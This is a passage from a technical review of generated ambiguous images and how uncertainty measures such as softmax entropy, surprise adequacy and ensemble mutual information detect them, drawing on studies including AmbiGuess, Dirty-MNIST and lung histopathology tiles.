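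More generally, if the likeliest class has a probability of at most $m$ in each of these images, and the Bayes error is $\mathcal{E}$, then

$$f \le \frac{\mathcal{E}}{1-m}$$

For the AmbiGuess test limit, $m$ is 0.625. The table shows both limits applied to two of the flows that Theisen and colleagues trained, for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and to Khorasani and colleagues' flows for animal faces and ImageNet-64.

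| Flow trained on | Bayes error | Most images that can be 50/50 | Most images within the AmbiGuess limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.011% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Animal faces | 0.23% | 0.46% | 0.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-64 | 4.03% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

A flow would reach these upper bounds only if all its other images were perfectly clear. Collecting 10,000 images within the AmbiGuess limit would require generating at least 93,000 images from the ImageNet-64 flows, 1.6 million animal faces or 35 million digits. The bound for MNIST is about three images in 10,000, close to the "few" clearly ambiguous digits that Weiss and colleagues found in the 10,000-image MNIST test set. All the figures describe the flows' own images and would be different if the flows modelled the overlap between classes incorrectly.

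Raising a flow's temperature, which widens its clusters of codes, makes ambiguous images more common but less realistic. Theisen and colleagues treat a temperature of 1 as the best approximation to the real data, because it gives unseen real images the highest likelihood. The geometry of the codes suggests that the images change quickly above 1. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has a code of 1,024 numbers. Random draws from a Gaussian with that many dimensions nearly all lie between 30 and 34 standard deviations from the centre, because the typical distance is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. At a temperature of 1.5, the draws lie about 48 of the original standard deviations from the centre. If the real images' codes follow the Gaussian as intended, practically none of them lie that far out, so the flow has to generate images from codes unlike any in its training.

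Even at a temperature of 1, requiring exact probabilities lowers image quality. The flows of Khorasani and colleagues have an FID of 28.4 on animal faces and 13.5 on ImageNet-64. They note that diffusion models do better, and explain that flows trade sharpness for exact likelihoods. Diversity was less affected, with a coverage of about 90% on both datasets.

Khorasani and colleagues also checked whether the flows had copied their training images. For 36% of the generated animal faces, a training image lay within a feature distance of 10, compared with 6.5% on ImageNet-64. They inspected these close matches and report that the generated images share the pose and lighting of the training images but show different animals.

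These scores are weak evidence about the quality of the ambiguous images in particular. At most about one animal face in 160 falls within the AmbiGuess limit, so all of those faces could be malformed without much effect on the FID of the whole set. Malformed faces may even be overrepresented among them, since one way a generator can fail is by producing a face that is half dog and half cat.

### Lung tissue between two cancers

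Some medical images are naturally ambiguous. Pathologists sometimes can't distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma in ordinary stained tissue, and guidelines recommend additional stains for such cases. In *Uncertainty-Informed Deep Learning Models Enable High-Confidence Predictions for Digital Histopathology*, Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) trained StyleGAN2 on small tiles from slides of both cancers and generated intermediate tiles from points between the embeddings of the two classes. They combined these tiles into artificial slides of 1,000 tiles each and gave each slide one of the two diagnoses at random.

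Dolezal and colleagues take a classifier's outputs as confirmation that the tiles are intermediate, because the outputs for 1,000 of them were spread evenly between the two diagnoses. But outputs for evenly ambiguous tiles should cluster around 0.5. With an even spread from 0 to 1, only a quarter of the outputs fall between 0.375 and 0.625, and another quarter are below 0.125 or above 0.875. Many tiles may therefore be clear examples of one cancer, at least judging by this classifier's outputs.

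Grouping the tiles hides the problem, because a slide can also average 0.5 when each of its 1,000 tiles clearly shows one cancer or the other. Such a slide would show both cancers. Real tumours like this are called adenosquamous carcinomas, and Dolezal and colleagues removed them from their real data. The difference between an image that shows both classes and one that could show either therefore matters as much here as it does for shoes and bags.

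They added the artificial slides to the training and validation data of networks that classify the two cancers. When artificial slides made up half the data, the networks' AUC-ROC (here the chance that a random slide of one cancer scores higher than a random slide of the other) fell from 0.939 to 0.811. Most of this fall was unavoidable. In about a quarter of the comparisons, both slides are artificial and their diagnoses are random, so the AUC-ROC on those is 0.5. If it stayed at 0.939 for the rest, the overall AUC-ROC would be 0.83.

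Dolezal and colleagues also had the networks set aside slides with uncertain predictions. The networks made confident predictions for at most 0.8% of the artificial slides, compared with 71% to 93% of the real ones. Ambiguity may not explain all of this difference, because the artificial slides also differ from the real ones in style, and the networks had been trained on them with random diagnoses. As with AmbiGuess, clear examples from the same generator would show how much of the uncertainty is due to style.

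### Photographs, faces and the duck–rabbit

Several methods for richer images use a classifier to find the ambiguity. Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure behind variMNIST on ImageNet photographs and found it easier to make people disagree about photographs than about digits. They chose a diffusion model because earlier images made to expose differences between networks and people often looked unnatural, and participants struggled to recognise them.

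*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the idea to facial expressions in two stages. A diffusion model guided by a classifier generates an ambiguous face, then a larger diffusion model, Stable Diffusion XL, makes it look more natural. The second stage could also make the expression less ambiguous, so people have to label the finished image.

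In most test generation, ambiguity is an unwanted side effect. In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) used BigGAN, which generates ImageNet-style photographs, to change an object's shape, position or colour until the tested network misclassified it. The object's class was supposed to stay the same. In their earlier experiments with this method, people agreed that it had for about 80% of the images. The other 20% may include some ambiguous images as well as objects that had clearly become something else.

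Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated ambiguous pictures without a classifier. They used Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. A separate network, CLIP, first turns the text into an embedding, so they mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{duck}} + \alpha\,e_{\text{rabbit}}$$

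They made 300 pictures, using five values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7, six settings for how strongly the picture should follow the text, and ten random starting points for each combination. They made another 300 for elephants and rabbits. The methods for richer images compare as follows:

| Method | Images | Source of labels | Role of a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Lung tissue | Random diagnoses | Checks the images |
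| Wei and colleagues | ImageNet photographs | People | Guides the generation |
| *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* | Facial expressions | People | Guides the generation |
| Hu and colleagues | Pairs of animals | People | None in generation |
| *Sphere Encoder 2* | ImageNet classes | None | None in the blending |
| Khorasani and colleagues | Animal faces, ImageNet-64 | Flows | None |

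The duck–rabbit pictures depend on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Many image classifiers are built on CLIP, so a test of one of these classifiers could share CLIP's mistakes.

In the duck–rabbit experiment, 19 participants saw each picture for half a second and had to choose one of the two animals. They were equally likely to choose either animal at an $\alpha$ between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on how strongly the pictures followed the text. Eight ImageNet classifiers switched from "duck" to "rabbit" at a lower $\alpha$, between 0.36 and 0.46. Hu and colleagues leave open whether this difference is due to the classifiers' training or to peculiarities of the generated pictures.

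The mixing proportion $\alpha$ is a poor substitute for people's answers, even though their balance point was close to 0.5. In the setting where the balance point was furthest from 0.5, at 0.469, the steepness of the response curve implies that people chose "rabbit" about 64% to 70% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$. The range is wide because the published steepness lies above its confidence interval.

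The response curve was also steeper for pictures that followed the text more closely. At the weakest setting, the answers stayed within the AmbiGuess limit if $\alpha$ was within about 0.03 to 0.04 of the balance point. At most of the stronger settings, the margin was 0.02 to 0.03. Following the text more closely usually gives a more recognisable animal, so here too the range of $\alpha$ that gives ambiguous pictures narrows as the pictures become clearer.

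However, the curves average over many pictures, so half the answers at a given $\alpha$ could be "rabbit" because half the pictures are plain rabbits and the others plain ducks. The existing answers could settle this, because the 19 participants should be divided over most of the pictures near the balance point if those pictures are individually ambiguous. Participants also couldn't answer "both" or "neither", so the results don't show whether the pictures look like possible animals. To learn about realism, Hu and colleagues would have to show the pictures again and allow more than two answers.

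## What such images reveal about uncertainty measures

Weiss and colleagues used the AmbiGuess images to compare 16 supervisors. Those that detected ambiguous images best were weaker on unfamiliar images, while those specialized for unfamiliar images mostly missed the ambiguous ones. This pattern makes sense, but every clear image in the comparison was real and every ambiguous one was generated, so some supervisors may have responded to the generator's style rather than to ambiguity.

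### Sixteen supervisors, four kinds of problem

The researchers trained each of their four architectures five times on a mixture of nominal and ambiguous images. They then calculated how well each supervisor separated nominal test images from ambiguous, corrupted, adversarial and invalid ones. The ambiguous images came from AmbiGuess, the corrupted ones from existing datasets of corrupted digit and clothing images, and the adversarial ones from four attacks. For invalid images, the researchers gave the digit classifiers images of clothing and the clothing classifiers images of digits.

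The supervisors belong to six families:

- Four softmax supervisors, among them softmax entropy and DeepGini, use a single output of one network.
- Four supervisors use Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. Leaving it on afterwards and running the same image several times gives a range of outputs, from which one can compute mutual information or predictive entropy (the entropy of the averaged output).
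- Three supervisors compute similar scores from an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks.
- Dissector trains a simple classifier on the activations of each layer, then measures how strongly these classifiers support the network's final answer.
- Three surprise adequacy measures compare the network's activations for a new image with those for the training images. LSA estimates how densely training activations of the predicted class surround the new one. MDSA measures the distance to that class, adjusted for the class's spread. DSA takes the distance to the nearest training activation of the predicted class and divides it by the distance from there to the nearest activation of another class.
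- An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the training images, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image.

The table gives the AUC-ROC of ten of the 16, with MNIST before the slash and Fashion-MNIST after it. The ensembles have no adversarial results because the attacks target a single network.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
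| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.97 / 0.89 | – | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | – | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Dissector | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
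| DSA | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| LSA | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| MDSA | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

Repeated training runs gave similar results, with an average standard deviation of 0.015. The appendix should give results for each architecture, but its averages are the same for all four and only the standard deviations differ. Four such different networks can't plausibly have the same averages to two decimal places on all 122 results, so the appendix probably repeats the overall averages. Readers therefore can't check whether the pattern holds for each architecture.

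### Why the two groups complement each other

A benchmark without ambiguous images would have made MDSA look far better than softmax entropy. Across the other three kinds of image, MDSA averages 0.93 on MNIST and 0.88 on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 0.79 and 0.69 for softmax entropy. Anyone who chose MDSA on that basis would have a supervisor that rates most ambiguous digits as safer than ordinary ones.

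Softmax scores depend on how the network divides its probability between classes, while surprise measures and autoencoders depend on how closely an image resembles the training data. If the training data includes ambiguous images, a digit halfway between 3 and 8 can resemble that data even though its class is still uncertain. A shoe doesn't resemble a digit classifier's training data, but the classifier may still give one digit a probability of 0.99.

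Weiss and colleagues attribute such confident mistakes to feature collapse, in which a network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same activations as a familiar one. This can only be part of the explanation, because the surprise measures also use the network's activations and still detect most invalid images. Some of the difference must remain in the activations even when it doesn't show in the softmax output.

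The softmax scores on adversarial images depend heavily on the attack. An attack that stops as soon as the network's prediction changes leaves the probability spread over several classes, which softmax entropy can detect. Weiss and colleagues point out that a stronger attack could push the wrong class's probability close to 100%, which would make softmax scores useless.

The autoencoder's results on invalid images show how much a supervisor's performance can depend on the dataset. An autoencoder trained on simple digits reconstructs clothing badly, so it scores a perfect 1.00 at detecting it. One trained on clothing scores only 0.49 on digits, apparently because it reconstructs them too well to flag them as invalid.

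Weiss and colleagues recommend using several different supervisors, although they report no results for a combination. The obvious combination is to raise an alarm if either softmax entropy or MDSA is high. But if each supervisor raises false alarms on 5% of nominal images, the combination could raise them on up to 10%.

### A score of 0.17

LSA's AUC-ROC of 0.17 means that it gives the nominal digit a higher surprise score in 83% of pairs of one nominal and one ambiguous digit. It separates the two groups almost as well as ensemble mutual information does, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its score would raise its AUC-ROC on ambiguous digits to 0.83, but would lower it on corrupted digits from 0.73 to 0.27.

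Weiss and colleagues say the low values confirm that surprise measures detect only unfamiliar images. That would explain a value near 0.5, since a measure that ignored ambiguity should do no better or worse than guessing. It would not explain a value of 0.17, which requires something that makes the ambiguous digits look more typical than real ones.

The generator is one possible cause. The ambiguous training and test images came from the same decoders, each of which generates images from codes of only two numbers, so many test images probably closely resemble training images. Real handwriting varies more. Another possible cause, compatible with the first, is that halfway digits lack the strong features of either class and produce weaker, more similar activations.

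DSA should have an advantage on ambiguous images, because they tend to lie close to a second class, which makes its denominator small. But it scores 0.48 on digits and 0.31 on fashion. Very similar images in the training set would explain this too, because they also make the numerator, the distance to the nearest image of the predicted class, very small.

### Separating ambiguity from the generator's style

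The softmax results have the same problem, and mixed training may make it worse. In the training data, every decoded image lies between two classes, and nearly every real image belongs clearly to one. A network could therefore learn to split its probability between two classes whenever an image has the smooth look of a decoder's output.

Generators leave measurable traces in their images. Khorasani and colleagues found that images from their flows had only 56–69% of the texture variance of real photographs. The decoders in AmbiGuess are a different kind of generator, but they too may smooth out fine details.

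Style alone probably can't explain all of the softmax results, because networks trained only on real digits also had much higher entropy on the ambiguous ones. However, an unfamiliar style can raise entropy by itself.

Clear digits decoded from the cluster centres could again serve as a control. Researchers would calculate two AUC-ROCs for each supervisor. The values below are invented to show how to read the results.

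| What the supervisor detects | Decoded ambiguous against decoded clear | Decoded clear against real clear |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| The generator's style | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Some of each | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Passing real test digits through the encoder and decoder would give an even closer comparison, because each decoded digit would have a real counterpart of the same shape. The networks should also train on some decoded clear digits with ordinary labels, so that style no longer predicts whether a label is split. Weiss and colleagues do not report a control of this kind.

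Khorasani and colleagues avoid the problem altogether by generating clear and ambiguous images with the same flows, so an image's ambiguity can't be inferred from its origin. They didn't use their images to compare supervisors, but others could.

Uncertainty measures can also be tested on real images that each have several human labels. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes such a test for photographs of facial expressions. The photographs on which annotators disagree most are treated as ambiguous, and the AUC-ROC measures how well the average softmax entropy of an ensemble's members identifies them. A separate test measures how well mutual information detects corrupted photographs and faces from another dataset.

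The same could be done for digits using the annotations that Pavlovic and colleagues collected. Much of the disagreement about the real MNIST digits may come from a single careless answer per digit, so a test should probably use only the digits with the most disagreement.

Results on real images may well be lower than 0.97, since softmax entropy correlated only weakly with human disagreement on CIFAR-10H. But the networks in that test had not trained on ambiguous images with split labels, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

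### What Dirty-MNIST shows

Mukhoti and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion with Dirty-MNIST in 2021. They found that softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but was unreliable on images of clothing.

They also proved why a single network's entropy is likely to be unreliable on unfamiliar images. Suppose an ensemble's predictive entropy is 0.69 for both an ambiguous digit and a shoe. Its networks agree about the digit but disagree about the shoe, so the mutual information is 0 for the digit and 0.50 for the shoe. Subtracting the mutual information from the predictive entropy gives the networks' average entropy, which is 0.69 for the digit and 0.19 for the shoe. At least one network must therefore give the shoe a lower entropy than it gives the digit, and someone using only that network would trust its answer for the shoe more.

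Their solution combines two measures. After training, they fit a Gaussian to the features of each class and calculate how dense the training data are around a new image. If the density is low, they treat the image as unfamiliar and disregard the softmax output. Otherwise, they use softmax entropy to decide whether the image is ambiguous. Feature density is closely related to MDSA, so the method combines measures from the two groups that complement each other in the study by Weiss and colleagues.

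Feature density worked only with a suitable network. Digits and clothing had clearly different densities in a ResNet-18 with a constraint that keeps different inputs apart, but their densities overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older architectures without the constraint.

Mukhoti and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly large subsets of Dirty-MNIST. Feature density rose with more data while softmax entropy stayed roughly the same, as expected if feature density measures epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty.

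In more recent work on Bayesian networks, Borras and colleagues found a similar division. At ordinary numerical precision, their network's softmax entropy separated ambiguous digits from clear ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.97, and its mutual information separated clothing from digits with an AUC-ROC of 0.85. With 4-bit numbers the scores were 0.96 and 0.86, but with 3-bit numbers the score for mutual information fell to 0.75.

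The separation also depended on the network's activation function. With ReLU, the most common one, ambiguous digits and clothing overlapped heavily in the plot of the two measures, while SoftPlus, a smoother function, kept them apart. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, also reports that the activation function strongly affects uncertainty estimates in Bayesian networks.

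An AUC-ROC alone is not enough to judge how well the two kinds of uncertainty are separated. When Borras and colleagues reduced only the precision of the stored parameters, the AUC-ROC for clothing rose from 0.85 at 4 bits to 0.93 at 3 bits, yet they report that the two kinds became harder to separate. This is possible because high mutual information on clothing raises the AUC-ROC even if softmax entropy is high there too.

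### Mutual information also rises on ambiguous images

If mutual information measured only epistemic uncertainty, it should score about 0.5 as a detector of familiar ambiguous images. In the study by Weiss and colleagues, ensemble mutual information scored 0.84 on ambiguous digits. It detected ambiguity less well than softmax entropy did, but its score was still high enough to make it a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty alone.

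Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose the networks in an ensemble return a probability of about $p$ for one class and $1-p$ for another, and the difference between their raw scores for the two classes varies slightly, with variance $\sigma^2$. Their mutual information is then approximately

$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,p(1-p)$$

This is $0.125\sigma^2$ when $p$ is 0.5 but only about $0.005\sigma^2$ when $p$ is 0.99. The same variation in raw scores therefore produces 25 times as much mutual information on an evenly ambiguous image as on a clear one. On Fashion-MNIST, where ensemble mutual information scored 0.57, the nominal images are harder to classify, so the networks probably disagree about many of them too.

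The two kinds of uncertainty also seem hard to separate on photographs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark from 2024 in which the standard aleatoric and epistemic scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's makers concluded that current methods fail to separate the two. But a high correlation is weak evidence of this on a dataset with few ambiguous photographs, because difficult photographs may raise both scores. A test set should include some images that are ambiguous but familiar and others that are clear but unfamiliar, so that a good pair of measures would rank them differently.

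In 2026, Hofman and colleagues found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at identifying the ImageNet photographs it was likely to misclassify, but ensembles and some newer methods clearly beat it at detecting photographs from other datasets. They didn't test ambiguous images separately, so their results support only half of the pattern in the 16-supervisor study.

### Does the choice of test set change the ranking?

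None of these studies shows whether uncertainty measures rank differently on dependent and independent test sets. Weiss and colleagues ran their supervisors on AmbiGuess images but not on Ambiguous-MNIST, and the Dirty-MNIST studies used only Ambiguous-MNIST. The circularity argument is a good reason to expect a difference, but these results don't show how large it would be.

Running the same supervisors on both datasets would help, but the two generators also differ in style and in how ambiguous their images are. A cleaner test would be to discard the AmbiGuess images with the highest ensemble mutual information, as Mukhoti and colleagues did with their own images. If mutual information's score then drops from 0.84 while softmax entropy's stays at 0.97, the filter is responsible.

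### Ranking test inputs

Ambiguous images can also be used to judge test prioritizers, which rank unlabelled images so that developers can check the likely failures first. One such method, DeepGini, has an AUC-ROC of 0.96 on ambiguous digits and 0.78 on corrupted ones, which suggests that it would rank most ambiguous digits near the top.

Whether ranking ambiguous images first is desirable depends on what the developers want. Suppose a collection contains 100 evenly ambiguous digits and 100 clear digits that the network misclassifies, and the developers have time to check 100 images. They will find 100 failures if a method ranks the clear mistakes first, but only about 50 apparent failures if it ranks the ambiguous digits first, because a single-class label agrees with the network on about half of those. Training on digits similar to the clear mistakes could also correct many of them.

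Probabilistic labels let testers tell these failures apart. The network has made a clear mistake if the label gives its answer a probability near zero, but when the label is almost evenly split, no amount of training would make a single answer reliable. Weiss and colleagues therefore say that a prioritizer should rank ambiguous images high for finding likely misclassifications, but low for choosing new training data.

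### Choosing training images

In active learning, a network repeatedly selects new images for people to label and then trains on them.

In the experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues in which most of the available digits were ambiguous, feature density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, well above the highest accuracy softmax entropy reached. When all the available digits were clear, feature density reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels and softmax entropy reached it with 245.

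Mukhoti and colleagues did not use feature density to select the ambiguous digits, so its success is better evidence than that of mutual information, which they had used as a filter. But the collection held ten nearly identical copies of each ambiguous digit. Once a network has trained on one copy, the other nine should have high feature density, meaning that they resemble the training data, while softmax entropy can remain high on all of them. The duplicates may therefore have made softmax entropy look worse than it would on a more varied collection.

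Exact label probabilities allow a more direct test. Khorasani and colleagues got better results when they selected ImageNet-64 images by exact epistemic error than when they used softmax entropy or random selection, and they needed 47.8% fewer labels than with softmax entropy to reach the same intermediate accuracy.

Avoiding ambiguous images may account for only part of this advantage. Suppose a network gives a clear photograph of a cat a probability of 0.99 for dog and 0.01 for cat. The softmax entropy is only 0.06, so selecting by entropy would miss the image, but the exact epistemic error is 4.6. The exact method can also find confident mistakes because it uses the correct labels. To isolate the effect of ambiguity, researchers could use those labels only to remove ambiguous images, then choose among the rest by softmax entropy.

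On the animal faces, all the methods ended with about 97–98% accuracy, which is unsurprising with only three classes and few ambiguous images. The labels may be less exact than those for ImageNet-64. Khorasani and colleagues mention a smoothing temperature of 500 for the animal faces and 1 for ImageNet. If they divided the log-densities by the temperature before applying Bayes' rule, the animal-face labels are softer than the true probabilities under the flows.

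Hofman and colleagues found the opposite of what the theory predicts when they used estimated uncertainty, as one has to in practice. On two tabular datasets, choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone, and on CIFAR-10 it worked at least as well. The best strategy on CIFAR-10 was margin sampling, which picks the images with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities and so does not exclude ambiguous ones.

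One possible explanation is that aleatoric uncertainty is high near decision boundaries, where new labels are useful. Another is that poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be limiting the theoretically better method. The results on exact probabilities are compatible with both. Margin sampling seems the safer choice for ordinary datasets with few ambiguous images. For collections dominated by ambiguous images, it is worth testing whether a measure such as feature density can exclude them.
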